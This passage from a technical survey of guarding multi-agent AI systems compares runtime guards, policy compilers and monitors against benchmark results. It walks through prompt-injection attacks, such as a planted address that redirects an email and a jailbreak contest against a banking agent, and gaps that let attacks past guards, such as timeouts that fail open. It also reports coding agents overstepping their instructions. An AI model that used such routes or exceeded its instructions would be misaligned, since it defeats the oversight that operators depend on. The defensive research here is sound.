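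None of these tests included an attacker. Xiang and colleagues describe the enforcement as deterministic, which is true of running the program. But a model writes a new program for each request after reading the user's question and the agent's log, either of which could contain hostile text. The first premise therefore applies to the step that writes the code. Hospital permissions of this kind are a fixed table of roles and columns, which a database can enforce by itself once it has a verified role. GuardAgent would be more useful to an operator who can't change the database.

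*ShieldAgent* (2025) starts with rules extracted in advance from policy documents, so the model doesn't have to write new checks. At run time it plans how to verify the relevant rules, again using similar past cases as examples, and uses tools to decide whether each condition in a rule is true. Separating the rules from the facts makes the reasoning easier to inspect. But a model still helps establish the facts, so an attacker who misleads it about one condition can get a wrong verdict even if the rule is correct.

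### How much of a policy fixed rules can enforce

Hong and colleagues looked for written requirements in 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security. Of these, 61% gave the agent no requirements, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", a word they left undefined. Only seven benchmarks had requirements specific enough to verify.

The researchers then analysed three policies sentence by sentence. Two came from those seven benchmarks and cover an airline's customer service and an in-car voice assistant. They had language models write the third, for an assistant that handles medical records. Fixed rules could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 requirements that applied to the agent's behaviour: 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant.

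Most of the rules are simple. For example, the software checks that a ticket belongs to the user before cancelling it. Only 5 of the 93 requirements needed anything more complex, such as tracking the order of actions or the flow of information. The rest needed checks on a tool's inputs, restrictions on output format, a fixed confirmation step or a fixed reply.

The 33 requirements that rules couldn't enforce fell into four groups:

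- **Manner:** a medical assistant should stay neutral in tone.
- **Invention:** the agent shouldn't state anything that neither the user nor a tool has provided.
- **Procedure:** the agent should ask for the user's details before the details of the trip.
- **Common sense:** the agent has to recognise what counts as an explicit request.

The 74% figure doesn't apply to company policies in general, because Hong and colleagues chose benchmarks that already stated verifiable requirements, and most of the 80 benchmarks did not. But they regard the figure as a lower bound, since other kinds of rule might cover more.

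The researchers measured how rules in code affected agents by running each agent with the full policy in its prompt, first without those rules and then with them.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable requirement, without rules | Tasks completed without rules | Tasks completed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
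| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to make the medical agent break a requirement, it did so in 62% of runs. With the rules in place, the rate is zero in every case, but only because the same rules both define violations and block them. The increase in task completion is more informative. It appears in every row, though only the last two increases are statistically significant. The researchers suggest that when a rule blocks an action and explains why, the agent can try a permitted alternative, whereas an unguarded agent would have finished with the wrong result.

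To check who owns a ticket, the researchers added the user's identifier to the cancellation tool's inputs, but the agent fills it in, which weakens the security claim. An attacker who had misled the agent could presumably get it to supply the real owner's identifier and pass the check. In deployment, code should take the identifier from a verified token, because a fixed rule gives a guarantee only if the attacker can't control the facts it checks.

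Rules about order matter for access too, because a user must prove who they are before an agent opens their records. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an agent guarded by a second language model opened a customer's order without first confirming who was asking. The paper's system, Agent-C, records tool calls and uses a logic solver to check whether the next call would break an ordering rule. If it would, the model has to generate a different call. On retail and airline tasks, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and both models completed slightly more tasks.

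### Compiling a written policy into rules

Someone has to turn the policy into rules, and companies write their policies in prose. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, use a language model for the translation but keep it out of the enforcement. Their compiler works in four passes:

1. Code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It can choose only from a prepared list of conditions and tools, and it repeats the job five times so that the compiler can discard proposals without majority support.
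3. Code checks each proposed rule against the list of tools and their inputs, then repairs or rejects those that can't work.
4. Code writes out the surviving rules, each with the clause it came from.

The clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", for instance, becomes a rule that blocks the flight-change tool whenever the booking's cabin is basic economy. At run time, a gate in ordinary code checks every tool call against the rules in microseconds. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming the user approved something, and each approval works only once.

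The third pass was essential. It repaired or rejected 37% of proposed rules for an airline policy and 13% for a retail policy. It also merged duplicates and removed minority proposals. In total, it reduced 79 airline candidates to 10 rules and 53 retail candidates to 5. There were several kinds of translation error.

| What the policy required | What the proposed rule did | Consequence if enforced |
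|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the user at the start | Blocked all tools before authentication, including the two that authenticate | No conversation could get under way |
| Get the user's confirmation | Applied to eight tools that only look up or calculate | Checking a flight's status would need approval |
| Check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment | Forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue | The gate would refuse nearly all legitimate requests |

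The compiler can find the first two errors by comparing each rule with the list of tools. The third rule has a valid structure but is wrong. Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying recorded conversations that had ended well, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. Rules written by a larger model also need checking. When the researchers used a frontier model for the translation, one of its rules would have refused every call to all 14 airline tools.

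A company would probably notice these errors on the first day because they block too much. Errors that block too little are more dangerous. In tests on a simulated Slack workspace, one rule checked an input that the guarded tool didn't have, so it never fired. Attacks led to a harmful action in 15 of 105 cases. An extra check in the compiler found the mismatch and replaced the rule with a broader one, which stopped all 15 but cut the completion rate for harmless tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many of those tasks required the agent to act on a name or address it had found by reading, and the broader rule refused any target that the user hadn't named.

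The gate worked better on customer service. Without it, an agent using a 26-billion-parameter open model broke the airline policy in 66.3% of the calls that changed something, or 36.8% on a looser reading of the confirmation clause. With the gate, the rate was 2.6%. For the retail policy, the gate lowered the rate from 30.8% to 6.9%. Yu and colleagues also used AgentDojo's banking tasks to test Progent, an earlier system that can have a model write a separate policy for each user request.

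| Banking tasks | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Requests such as "pay the bill, like last month" account for most of Progent's failures. These requests don't name an account, so a policy written from them doesn't restrict who gets paid. NOMOS derives its rule from the bank's policy, which allows payments only to parties the user has named or dealt with before. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent diverted an injected payment to someone already in the account's history, which the policy permits. The rule also refuses a legitimate first payment if the account number appears only in the bill.

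Access control with NOMOS still requires judgement. A person has to prepare the list of conditions, and the compiler's checks can't establish that a condition means the same as the clause. But the model's judgement comes before deployment, when staff can review the result and an attacker has no part in the conversation. This answers the first premise better than GuardAgent does, because GuardAgent's model translates the policy again for every request.

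### Attributes and passports

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that can run rules like these. The system, which is unrelated to GuardAgent, uses attribute-based access control, meaning that it decides by comparing facts about the requester, the action and the target with written conditions. A small client intercepts each tool call and sends the details to the server. A policy can refer to the agent's identity and role, the tool's inputs, the destination address and earlier actions in the session. Fixed rules handle some calls, and a policy can send others to a language model or a person.

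This split fits the argument above, as long as calls reach the model only after passing the rules. Luo and colleagues don't report an attack success rate or latency, so how well it works is unknown. The agent's side also supplies the identity, role and trust level, which a company should tie to a verified token before relying on them. Protection for multi-agent systems is still only planned.

Uchibeke reports measurements for a related design, the Open Agent Passport. Each agent carries a signed document that lists what the agent may do and within what limits, such as a maximum sum per transaction. Before every tool call, code checks the passport and the relevant policy, then signs a record of the decision. If the decision service is unavailable, the call fails. The median decision took 53 milliseconds on the vendor's servers, and 99% took no more than 77 milliseconds, excluding network time.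 Running the check locally took 174 milliseconds, because each check started a new Python process.

In the attack test, members of the public tried to persuade a banking agent to make unauthorised transfers, with a $5,000 prize for the hardest level. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded, compared with none of 879 under the strictest policy. In several sessions, participants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the policy check still blocked it.

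The contrast illustrates the argument well but is weak evidence about this product. Uchibeke founded the company that sells it. Participants chose their own level, so the two groups may have differed. The paper also describes the strictest policy in two ways, once as granting no capabilities and a limit of $0, and once as allowing transfers to approved recipients. If the first description is right, the agent couldn't have transferred money to anyone, so a success rate of zero was certain. The paper gives no figure for legitimate transfers under that policy.

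The design has gaps that matter in a multi-agent system. Version 1.0 has no rules for delegation between agents. It also evaluates each call separately, so an attacker could split a forbidden transfer into several small ones, much as two permitted averages revealed Dana's salary. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a rival system, points out that the passport authenticates the agent, not the person behind each message. Without another check, the design would not distinguish the payroll manager from the analyst.

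### One policy sentence for the email agent

Suppose the company in the statistics example writes this policy: "Email department statistics only to colleagues whom the user has named, and share only what each recipient needs." A developer can turn most of it into rules that run whenever the email agent tries to send a message.

| Words in the policy | Rule in code |
|---|---|
| "department statistics" | Code copies headcounts and average salaries from the database's reply into a fixed template, with no free text |
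| "colleagues" | The address must be in the staff directory |
| "whom the user has named" | The address must match one that code took from the analyst's request at hop 1, before any agent read the database |
| "only what each recipient needs" | No complete rule exists |

If an attacker plants an outside address in a department name, the message fails the second and third rules. If the analyst pastes in a report template whose last line contains the attacker's address, the message passes the third rule because the address appears in her request, but it fails the second because the address isn't in the staff directory. If a dishonest colleague wrote the template and included their own address, the message would pass both. To catch that, the system would have to show the analyst the final list of recipients and wait for her approval.

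Writing the rules also means deciding cases that the policy doesn't cover. If the analyst writes "send it to Sam" and the directory lists two people called Sam, code should ask her which one she means rather than let a model guess. The fixed template prevents the agent from adding individual salaries or copying in a hostile instruction, but it also prevents the analyst from adding a friendly note. The company might allow a note that she types herself, since no agent needs to rewrite it.

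The last phrase of the policy still needs judgement. The developer can reduce how often with a table of roles that gives recruiters headcounts and payroll staff both figures. But a recruiter preparing salary offers may need the averages too, and no table will anticipate every such case. A model can help with these cases. It receives the analyst's request, the recipient's role and the names of the two fields, then approves the message, proposes leaving out a field, or asks the analyst. It cannot add a field or change the address. If it makes a mistake or someone fools it, a colleague the analyst named learns an average salary that the fixed rules already allowed in the email.

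## Where the guard sits and what it can see

The rule that stopped the misdirected email compared an address at hop 7 with one that code had copied from the analyst's request at hop 1. A guard can make that comparison only if it receives both events, so its position limits what it can check. Developers usually place guards at the entrance where users' messages arrive, inside each agent around its tool calls, or on the routes that carry messages between agents.

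| Position | Hops it covers | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | 1 | The analyst's payroll-auditor role-play | Anything that enters the system later |
| Inside the database agent | 2 to 5 | A hidden instruction in a returned row | What the email agent does with the summary |
| Inside the email agent | 6 to 9 | A tool call unrelated to its instructions | Whether those instructions reflect the analyst's request |
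| Routes between agents | 2, 5, 6, 9 | A summary carrying a request the analyst never made | The query, the raw rows and the call to the mail service |

An entrance guard would miss the attack through a department name, however accurate its detector, because the hostile text isn't in the message it reads. At hop 1, the analyst asks an honest question, and the guard rightly lets it through. The planted instruction enters at hop 4, after the entrance check, and the email leaves at hop 7. A second check on the final answer at hop 10 would find only a true statement that the email has been sent.

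### Which hops a common toolkit covers

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has three kinds of guardrails. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool guardrails only on the tools a developer attaches them to. In the statistics example, input and output guardrails would cover hops 1 and 10, and tool guardrails could cover hops 3, 4, 7 and 8.

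An input guardrail attached to the database agent wouldn't inspect the message between agents at hop 2, because input guardrails run only for the first agent, which here is the orchestrator. For systems with a managing agent, OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guide to the JavaScript version, describes two further gaps. Tool guardrails don't cover the tools that OpenAI hosts or the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and applying patches. Input guardrails also run in parallel with the agent by default to save time, so the agent may have used a tool before the guardrail stops it. Developers have to change that setting if they want the check to finish first.

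### A guard inside each agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a guard of the second type. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which models take over most of the approvals that users would otherwise give. A probe scans tool results and adds a warning if one looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. A classifier then judges the agent's actions before they run. Fixed rules allow file reads and edits inside the project, so the classifier mostly handles riskier actions such as shell commands and web requests.

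The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Like AlignmentCheck, it doesn't receive tool results. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which therefore can't influence its decision. Without tool results, the classifier can't trace where a value came from. If an agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

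On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise it to overwrite the code's shared history.

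Delegation makes consent harder to judge. When one Claude Code agent hands work to another, the second agent's classifier receives the first agent's instruction in place of a user message, so any delegated task looks fully authorised. The same would happen in the statistics example if the orchestrator had already adopted the attacker's address. A guard inside the email agent would see an instruction to write to that address and a matching tool call.

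Anthropic's solution is to check both ends of the handoff. Before the work goes out, a classifier that still has the user's request decides whether to allow the delegation. When the results come back, the classifier reviews everything the second agent did, in case something that agent read had compromised it. This return check only adds a warning. At hop 6, an outgoing check could compare the attacker's address with the colleague's address in the analyst's request.

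### How MAS-Guard combines the positions

MAS-Guard, which Kachuee and colleagues built at Oracle, puts guards inside agents and on the routes between them. Inside each agent, it runs up to three prompted models called local experts. These all use Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, whatever model the agent runs on.

| Local expert | Runs on | Main input | If it finds a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
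| User injection | User messages | The latest user message | Block |
| Tool-result injection | Tool results | Recent results and the latest user message | Block |
| Unintended tool call | Calls to tools not marked read-only | Earlier conversation, proposed calls and tool definitions | Ask the user |

The experts allow an event when they are unsure. They also keep only the latest 16 messages, so a long task could push the user's original request out of view.

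On the routes, the guard relies on documents that the system's owner writes. An Agent Charter is a contract for one role. It states the agent's objective, the message formats it may send and receive, the kinds of content and topics it must avoid, and its capabilities, such as internet access or code execution. A configuration called the Control Plane links each running agent to its Charter and lists which agents may contact each other.

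Suppose the orchestrator, misled by the planted instruction, sends the email agent the attacker's address at hop 6. MAS-Guard would handle the message as follows:

1. Code looks up the Charters of the orchestrator and the email agent. In the standard configuration, it isolates a message from an unknown agent.
2. Code checks the route. A blocked route takes priority over an allowed one, and a default applies to routes on neither list. The owner has allowed this route, so the message continues.
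3. Code checks the format and any capabilities involved. The message is plain text, which the email agent accepts.
4. A model compares the content with the Charters' topic rules. One of the paper's sample Charters forbids notifications to a recipient whom the authorised task doesn't name, so the model should report a violation.
5. Code applies the strictest verdict, in the order block, confirm, reflect (send the agent feedback) and allow.

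The semantic check in step 4 matters because the local expert at hop 7 would probably let the email through. That expert is instructed to judge whether an action suits the task, not whether the destination is right, and sending an email does suit the task. The other good opportunity to catch the attack is at hop 4, where the tool-result expert might recognise the planted instruction.

Taking the strictest verdict means the guard does not need another model to settle disagreements. It also means a new check can only make the guard stricter. If the semantic check wrongly blocks a message, approvals from other checks cannot release it, so adding checks can create false positives but not remove them.

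### Results on six benchmarks

Kachuee and colleagues tested the guard on 6,615 attacks and 1,850 harmless tasks from six benchmarks. The table gives attack success rates with GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent model. LlamaFirewall ran with PromptGuard, AlignmentCheck and its scanner for unsafe code.

| Benchmark | What the attacker tries to do | No guard | LlamaFirewall | MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
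| ACIArena (multi-agent) | Spread instructions from one agent to others | 24.0% | 22.7% | 11.0% |
| AgentLeak (multi-agent) | Expose private data in answers, messages or tool calls | 23.1% | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| OmniLeak (multi-agent) | Steal database records by email | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| TAMAS (multi-agent) | Impersonate agents or make them collude | 7.6% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Agent Security Bench (single agent) | Make the agent run a malicious tool | 44.6% | 19.6% | 13.2% |
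| OverThink (single agent) | Waste the agent's reasoning on a decoy problem | 34.5% | 35.4% | 0.0% |
| Overall | | 27.1% | 22.1% | 4.8% |

The guard reduced the overall attack success rate from 30.6% to 4.2% with Muse-Glimmer-30B and from 30.9% to 8.8% with Grok-4.3. Grok remained much more vulnerable on some tests. For example, 26.6% of ACIArena attacks still succeeded with the guard on.

The overall rate counts every attack equally, so large benchmarks dominate it. OverThink supplies over a third of the attacks, and its attacker only makes the model use more computing time. Roughly four-fifths of the improvement with GPT-5.6-Terra comes from OverThink and Agent Security Bench, neither of which involves more than one agent. On the four multi-agent benchmarks alone, the published rates imply a fall from 14.0% to 5.0%, which is still large but smaller than the overall improvement.

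To meet the paper's utility criterion, a guarded system's completion rate for harmless tasks must reach the lower end of the unguarded system's 95% confidence interval. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the unguarded system completed 50.0%, which set the minimum at 47.9%. MAS-Guard completed 48.4% and LlamaFirewall 48.5%. The test is fairly generous, because a guarded system can complete about 4% fewer harmless tasks than the unguarded system and still pass. A smaller benchmark would have a wider interval and allow a larger drop. But the criterion did exclude some strong rivals, including FIDES, which hides untrusted data from the planning model. FIDES cut attack success to 8.2% but completed only 43.3% of harmless tasks.

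Stopping an attack doesn't always allow the user's task to be completed. In one Agent Security Bench case, an attacker added an instruction to an ordinary request for a summary, telling the agent to steal a researcher's identity. MAS-Guard blocked the whole message, so the user got no summary. Another guard let the message through and blocked the malicious tool call later, but by then the agent had abandoned the summary. A third defence only marked the input as untrusted, and the agent could still finish part of the work.

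None of the reported attacks was adapted to MAS-Guard. They came from existing benchmarks, except OmniLeak's, which the researchers generated for their reconstruction. The 4.8% therefore applies to attackers who haven't studied the guard.

### Which parts did the work

Kachuee and colleagues also ran the guard with some parts switched off. The last column of the table was calculated from their results for each benchmark, weighted by the number of attacks.

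| Parts switched on | Attack success, all six | Attack success, four multi-agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 14.0% |
| Fixed checks | 26.4% | 13.3% |
| Semantic checks | 21.7% | 5.5% |
| Local experts | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Local experts and semantic checks | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| All three | 4.8% | 5.0% |

On the multi-agent benchmarks, semantic checks on the routes were about twice as effective as local experts, and adding the experts to them made little difference, although the experts appear to provide most of the protection across all six benchmarks. On ACIArena, local experts reduced attack success only from 24.0% to 23.8%. In a typical ACIArena attack, a compromised agent sends another agent a message that looks like ordinary work, so an expert that checks user input or tool results for injected instructions is unlikely to flag it.

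In a case from TAMAS, a user who claimed to be a director of online learning expanded a request about one student's quiz into a demand for every student's raw data. The local experts let the message through, and it had a valid format and needed no forbidden capability. But the semantic check blocked it because the request went beyond the agent's assigned role.

The semantic checks had unusually detailed policies. A language model wrote the Charters from each benchmark's documentation and from sample cases, which the researchers kept separate from the test cases. For ACIArena, the forbidden topics included the benchmark's invented private identity, along with answer tampering and other goals its attackers pursue. For AgentLeak, software produced a new Charter for every case, listing the fields that agents could and couldn't share. LlamaFirewall had no Charters. A company that writes one general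 Charter per agent should expect weaker results and may also see harmless work blocked. Even with these detailed policies, the semantic check once blocked an AgentLeak request for exactly the fields that its Charter allowed.

### Why the fixed checks did so little

MAS-Guard's fixed checks alone lowered attack success by less than one percentage point, whereas a policy check in ordinary code stopped every unsafe action in Safin and colleagues' four-agent experiment. These results are compatible because the checks test different things. The policy check tested whether the Executor was allowed to take a particular action on particular resources. MAS-Guard's fixed checks establish whether two agents may communicate, whether the message has an accepted format, and whether an agent may use a general capability such as internet access.

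Most attacks break none of those rules. In the misdirected-email attack, the summary takes its usual route from the database agent to the orchestrator, then to the email agent. Every message is plain text, and the email agent is supposed to send mail. A rule that stops the database agent from contacting the mail service directly would not block this attack, because the attacker can use the normal route.

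The fixed checks also had little to enforce in these benchmarks. OverThink had no Charter checks, the researchers turned off capability checks for Agent Security Bench, and their ACIArena configuration let messages pass on unlisted routes. The fixed checks' small contribution is therefore weak evidence against fixed rules in general. Where such a rule did apply, it worked without any judgement of intent. In one ACIArena attack, for example, a ban on web addresses in messages stopped a compromised agent from sending code that reported to an outside address.

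### Agents whose inner steps are hidden

A guard can inspect an agent's tool calls only if the agent's software provides a place to intercept them, and agents bought from other companies often don't provide one. Suppose the email agent is an outside service that the orchestrator reaches through the A2A protocol. The guard can read the request at hop 6 and the reply at hop 9, but hops 7 and 8 take place on the other company's computers. If the outside agent sends a second copy of the email to an attacker, its reply can still read "message sent".

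Kachuee and colleagues acknowledge that their guard can check only a hidden agent's inputs and outputs, so it may miss an injection, corrupted memory or secret tool use inside the agent. The harm may already have happened by the time a suspicious reply arrives. They don't report a separate result for systems that contain hidden agents.

The most useful check on a hidden agent therefore comes before any data leaves the company. At hop 6, code can confirm the recipient and send only the approved headcounts and averages. The company can go further by having the outside agent draft the message and using the company's own software to send it. The guard can then block the call to the mail service, and the outside company never needs a mail token.

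MAS-Guard also assumes that the orchestration layer, the software that carries messages between agents, is trustworthy. This layer is separate from the orchestrator, which is a model-based agent that an attacker might mislead. The guard can cope with a misled orchestrator because it still receives the orchestrator's messages. But an attacker who controls the orchestration layer can deliver messages without showing them to the guard, or change the sender's name. The paper's threat model excludes these attacks, which are another reason for the database and the mail service to keep verifying tokens themselves.

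### The guard's own privileges and failures

A guard regularly reads hostile text, so its designer should assume that some attacks will succeed. MAS-Guard's local experts limit the damage by returning only "allow" or "block" with a short reason, and code decides what happens next. A misled expert can let a bad event through or stop a good one, but it can't take actions such as sending an email. If a guard had its own mail token or database access, an attacker could trick it into misusing them (the confused deputy problem).

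The guard's access to information needs limits too. In its advice on security-testing agents, OpenAI recommends giving a separate reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it. Without such limits, a guard on every route might read, and perhaps log, all the salary data the company is trying to protect. But limiting the context also makes it harder to compare distant hops, because the guard has less text to work with. For the email, a good compromise would be to give the guard the analyst's request, the proposed recipient and the field names, but no salaries.

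A designer must also decide what happens if the guard crashes or takes too long. A guard that fails open lets the event proceed, while one that fails closed stops it. MAS-Guard fails open. In the tests, if it hadn't finished processing an event within 45 seconds, it would cancel the remaining checks, record the timeout and let the event through. LlamaFirewall's scanners also failed open in the comparison.

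Failing open keeps the system running during a fault, but it also lets attackers try to get past the guard by slowing it down instead of fooling it. OverThink shows that planted text can make a model reason for much longer than it needs to, and similar text aimed at the guard might use up its 45 seconds. OpenAI advises developers of security-testing agents to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable. Developers can easily overlook this choice. OpenAI's guardrails library, for instance, treats a guardrail's failure to run separately from a safety violation, and has a setting that raises an error when it happens.

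Failing closed also carries a risk, since anyone who can crash the guard can halt the company's work. The system may therefore need different rules for different actions. The statistics system could fail open when an agent looks up a public headcount, if the database still applies its own permissions, and fail closed before any email is sent.

### Human confirmation and approval fatigue

If a guard can't decide, it can ask the user. In the OpenAI toolkit, a tool call that needs approval pauses the run, and the application resumes it once someone has approved or rejected the call. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six agent frameworks, including OpenAI's. Five let a developer require approval before an action, but in all five, another action from the same step could go ahead while the first one waited. A user who rejects an email might find that the agent has already sent a related one.

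The bigger problem is that people stop reading the requests. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that relying too heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of "consent fatigue". It compares this to an attack in which a criminal with a stolen password sends the victim repeated login prompts until the victim taps "approve". Even without an attacker, an agent that asks too often can train its users to approve requests without reading them.

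Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an attempt to measure the effect. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this alone proves little because most of the requests are probably harmless. In a separate experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and once per session the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

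Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify a change in the default setting. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than someone protecting a real database. But the low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, because they were just as low at the start.

MAS-Guard's local expert for tool calls asks the user to confirm a suspicious action instead of blocking it. The benchmarks had no users, so Kachuee and colleagues withheld every such action, as if the user had refused. If real users approved most of these requests, more attacks would succeed than in the tests. More harmless tasks would also finish, because users could approve actions that the expert had wrongly questioned.

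A guard should therefore ask rarely, and only about things a person can judge quickly. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of these users may have wanted a different approach, but they were evidently reading the plans. NIST mentions work on "flight plans", which a user approves before the agent starts. In the statistics example, the analyst could approve one plan at hop 1 that names the two figures and her colleague's address. Code would then enforce the plan, and the guard would ask her again only if an agent tried to depart from it.

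## When layered checks fail together

A system with a detector, a reviewing agent and a policy check relies on defence in depth, which means using several protections so that the system stays safe even if some of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares the protections to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if three layers miss an attack with probabilities m₁, m₂ and m₃ and fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability m₁ × m₂ × m₃. Three mediocre layers can therefore make a good system if their failures are independent, but they are not independent if the layers tend to miss the same attacks.

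### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 attacks reach the statistics system, the detector misses 10% of attacks, the reviewing agent misses 20%, and the policy has no rule for 5% of harmful actions. An attack does harm only if it gets past all three checks.

| Assumption | Past the detector | Also past the reviewer | Also past the policy | Share that do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors are independent | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 0.1% |
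| The reviewer misses everything the detector misses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| The attacker also chooses only actions the policy lets through | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

The reviewer can have a 20% miss rate whether or not it misses the same attacks as the detector. A company that tests each layer separately therefore can't tell whether the combined miss rate is 0.1% or 0.5%.

Overlap alone could not let more than 5% of harmful actions through, because the policy would still stop 95% of them. The attacker raises that share to 10% by requesting only actions that the policy has no rule for. The policy's 5% miss rate applied to a particular mix of actions, and its miss rate for actions without a rule is 100%.

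Real layers usually overlap in part. For two layers that judge the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate at which both miss:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if they are independent. For the detector and the reviewer, the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.12ρ. A correlation of 0.4 would make it 6.8%, more than three times the 2% expected under independence. The worst case is 10%, when the reviewer misses every attack that the detector misses. The correlation is then only 0.67, because the reviewer also misses some attacks that the detector catches. A correlation of 0.4 therefore raises the joint miss rate 60% of the way from independence to the worst case.

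### Common causes

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several protections at once. Such a failure can arise in a multi-agent system in at least five ways.

| What the layers share | How one fault can defeat them together |
|---|---|
| Base model | Wording that misleads the model as a detector also misleads it as a reviewer |
| Hostile text | The database agent copies a planted instruction into its summary, so the reviewer reads it too |
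| Signing key | Whoever steals the key can forge tokens for every service that trusts it, as in the four-agent experiment |
| Author | A developer who forgets that users can edit department names leaves that case out of both the policy and its tests |
| Infrastructure | An outage at one model provider stops the detector and the reviewer |

Components often share a base model because it is convenient. In the four-agent experiment, the Researcher, Validator and observer were all the same Gemma model, and MAS-Guard's three local experts share another model. Separate instructions give each component a different job, but the components may still fail on the same inputs.

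It is harder to notice when checks share an author. Safin and colleagues, for example, wrote both their policy and the tasks that tested it. Hiring a second developer may not prevent shared mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. People with similar training had made similar mistakes in the same difficult places. Programs written by language models show the same pattern. In a study of twelve models and 224 programming problems, a majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. If a company has one model draft its policy and another draft the tests, the policy and tests are likely to share some gaps.

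Shared infrastructure matters most when guards fail open. If the detector and the reviewer call the same provider and both let events through after a timeout, an overload at that provider can disable both layers. A provider can also change the model behind a check. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes tests in which requests for Claude Opus 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was the model name in the call record. Yang didn't find that this made checks fail together, but if a company runs several checks through one provider, they could all change on the same day.

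### How far language models' errors overlap

Checks may share blind spots even when they use models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One had 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed on more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even after the analysis accounted for shared companies.

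Those percentages can't be used as joint miss rates for guards. A guard can get an attack wrong only by allowing it, so two guards that are both wrong about an attack always give the same answer. The relevant figure is how often both guards miss the same attack, and some later studies measured the equivalent for other tasks.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how the second sentence related to the first in 1,000 pairs of sentences. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because a third of the pairs came from those on which people disagreed most.

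Kohli converts the overlap into an effective number of judges with the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, the votes of nine judges provide about as much independent information as those of 2.2 judges with uncorrelated errors. This doesn't mean that any two of the models could replace the nine.

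Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had newer models choose the better of two responses. On a general set of 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the same formula, these three judges from three companies were worth about 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs concerning safety, their average accuracy was only 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

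The same study gives mixed evidence for the advice to avoid a shared base model. Among ten judges built from five small open models, the errors of judges from the same model family overlapped slightly less than those of other judges on one data set and considerably more on another. The clearest difference was between strong and weak models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07. But a weak model isn't necessarily a good second guard, because if either guard can block a request, every false alarm from the weaker one blocks a legitimate request.

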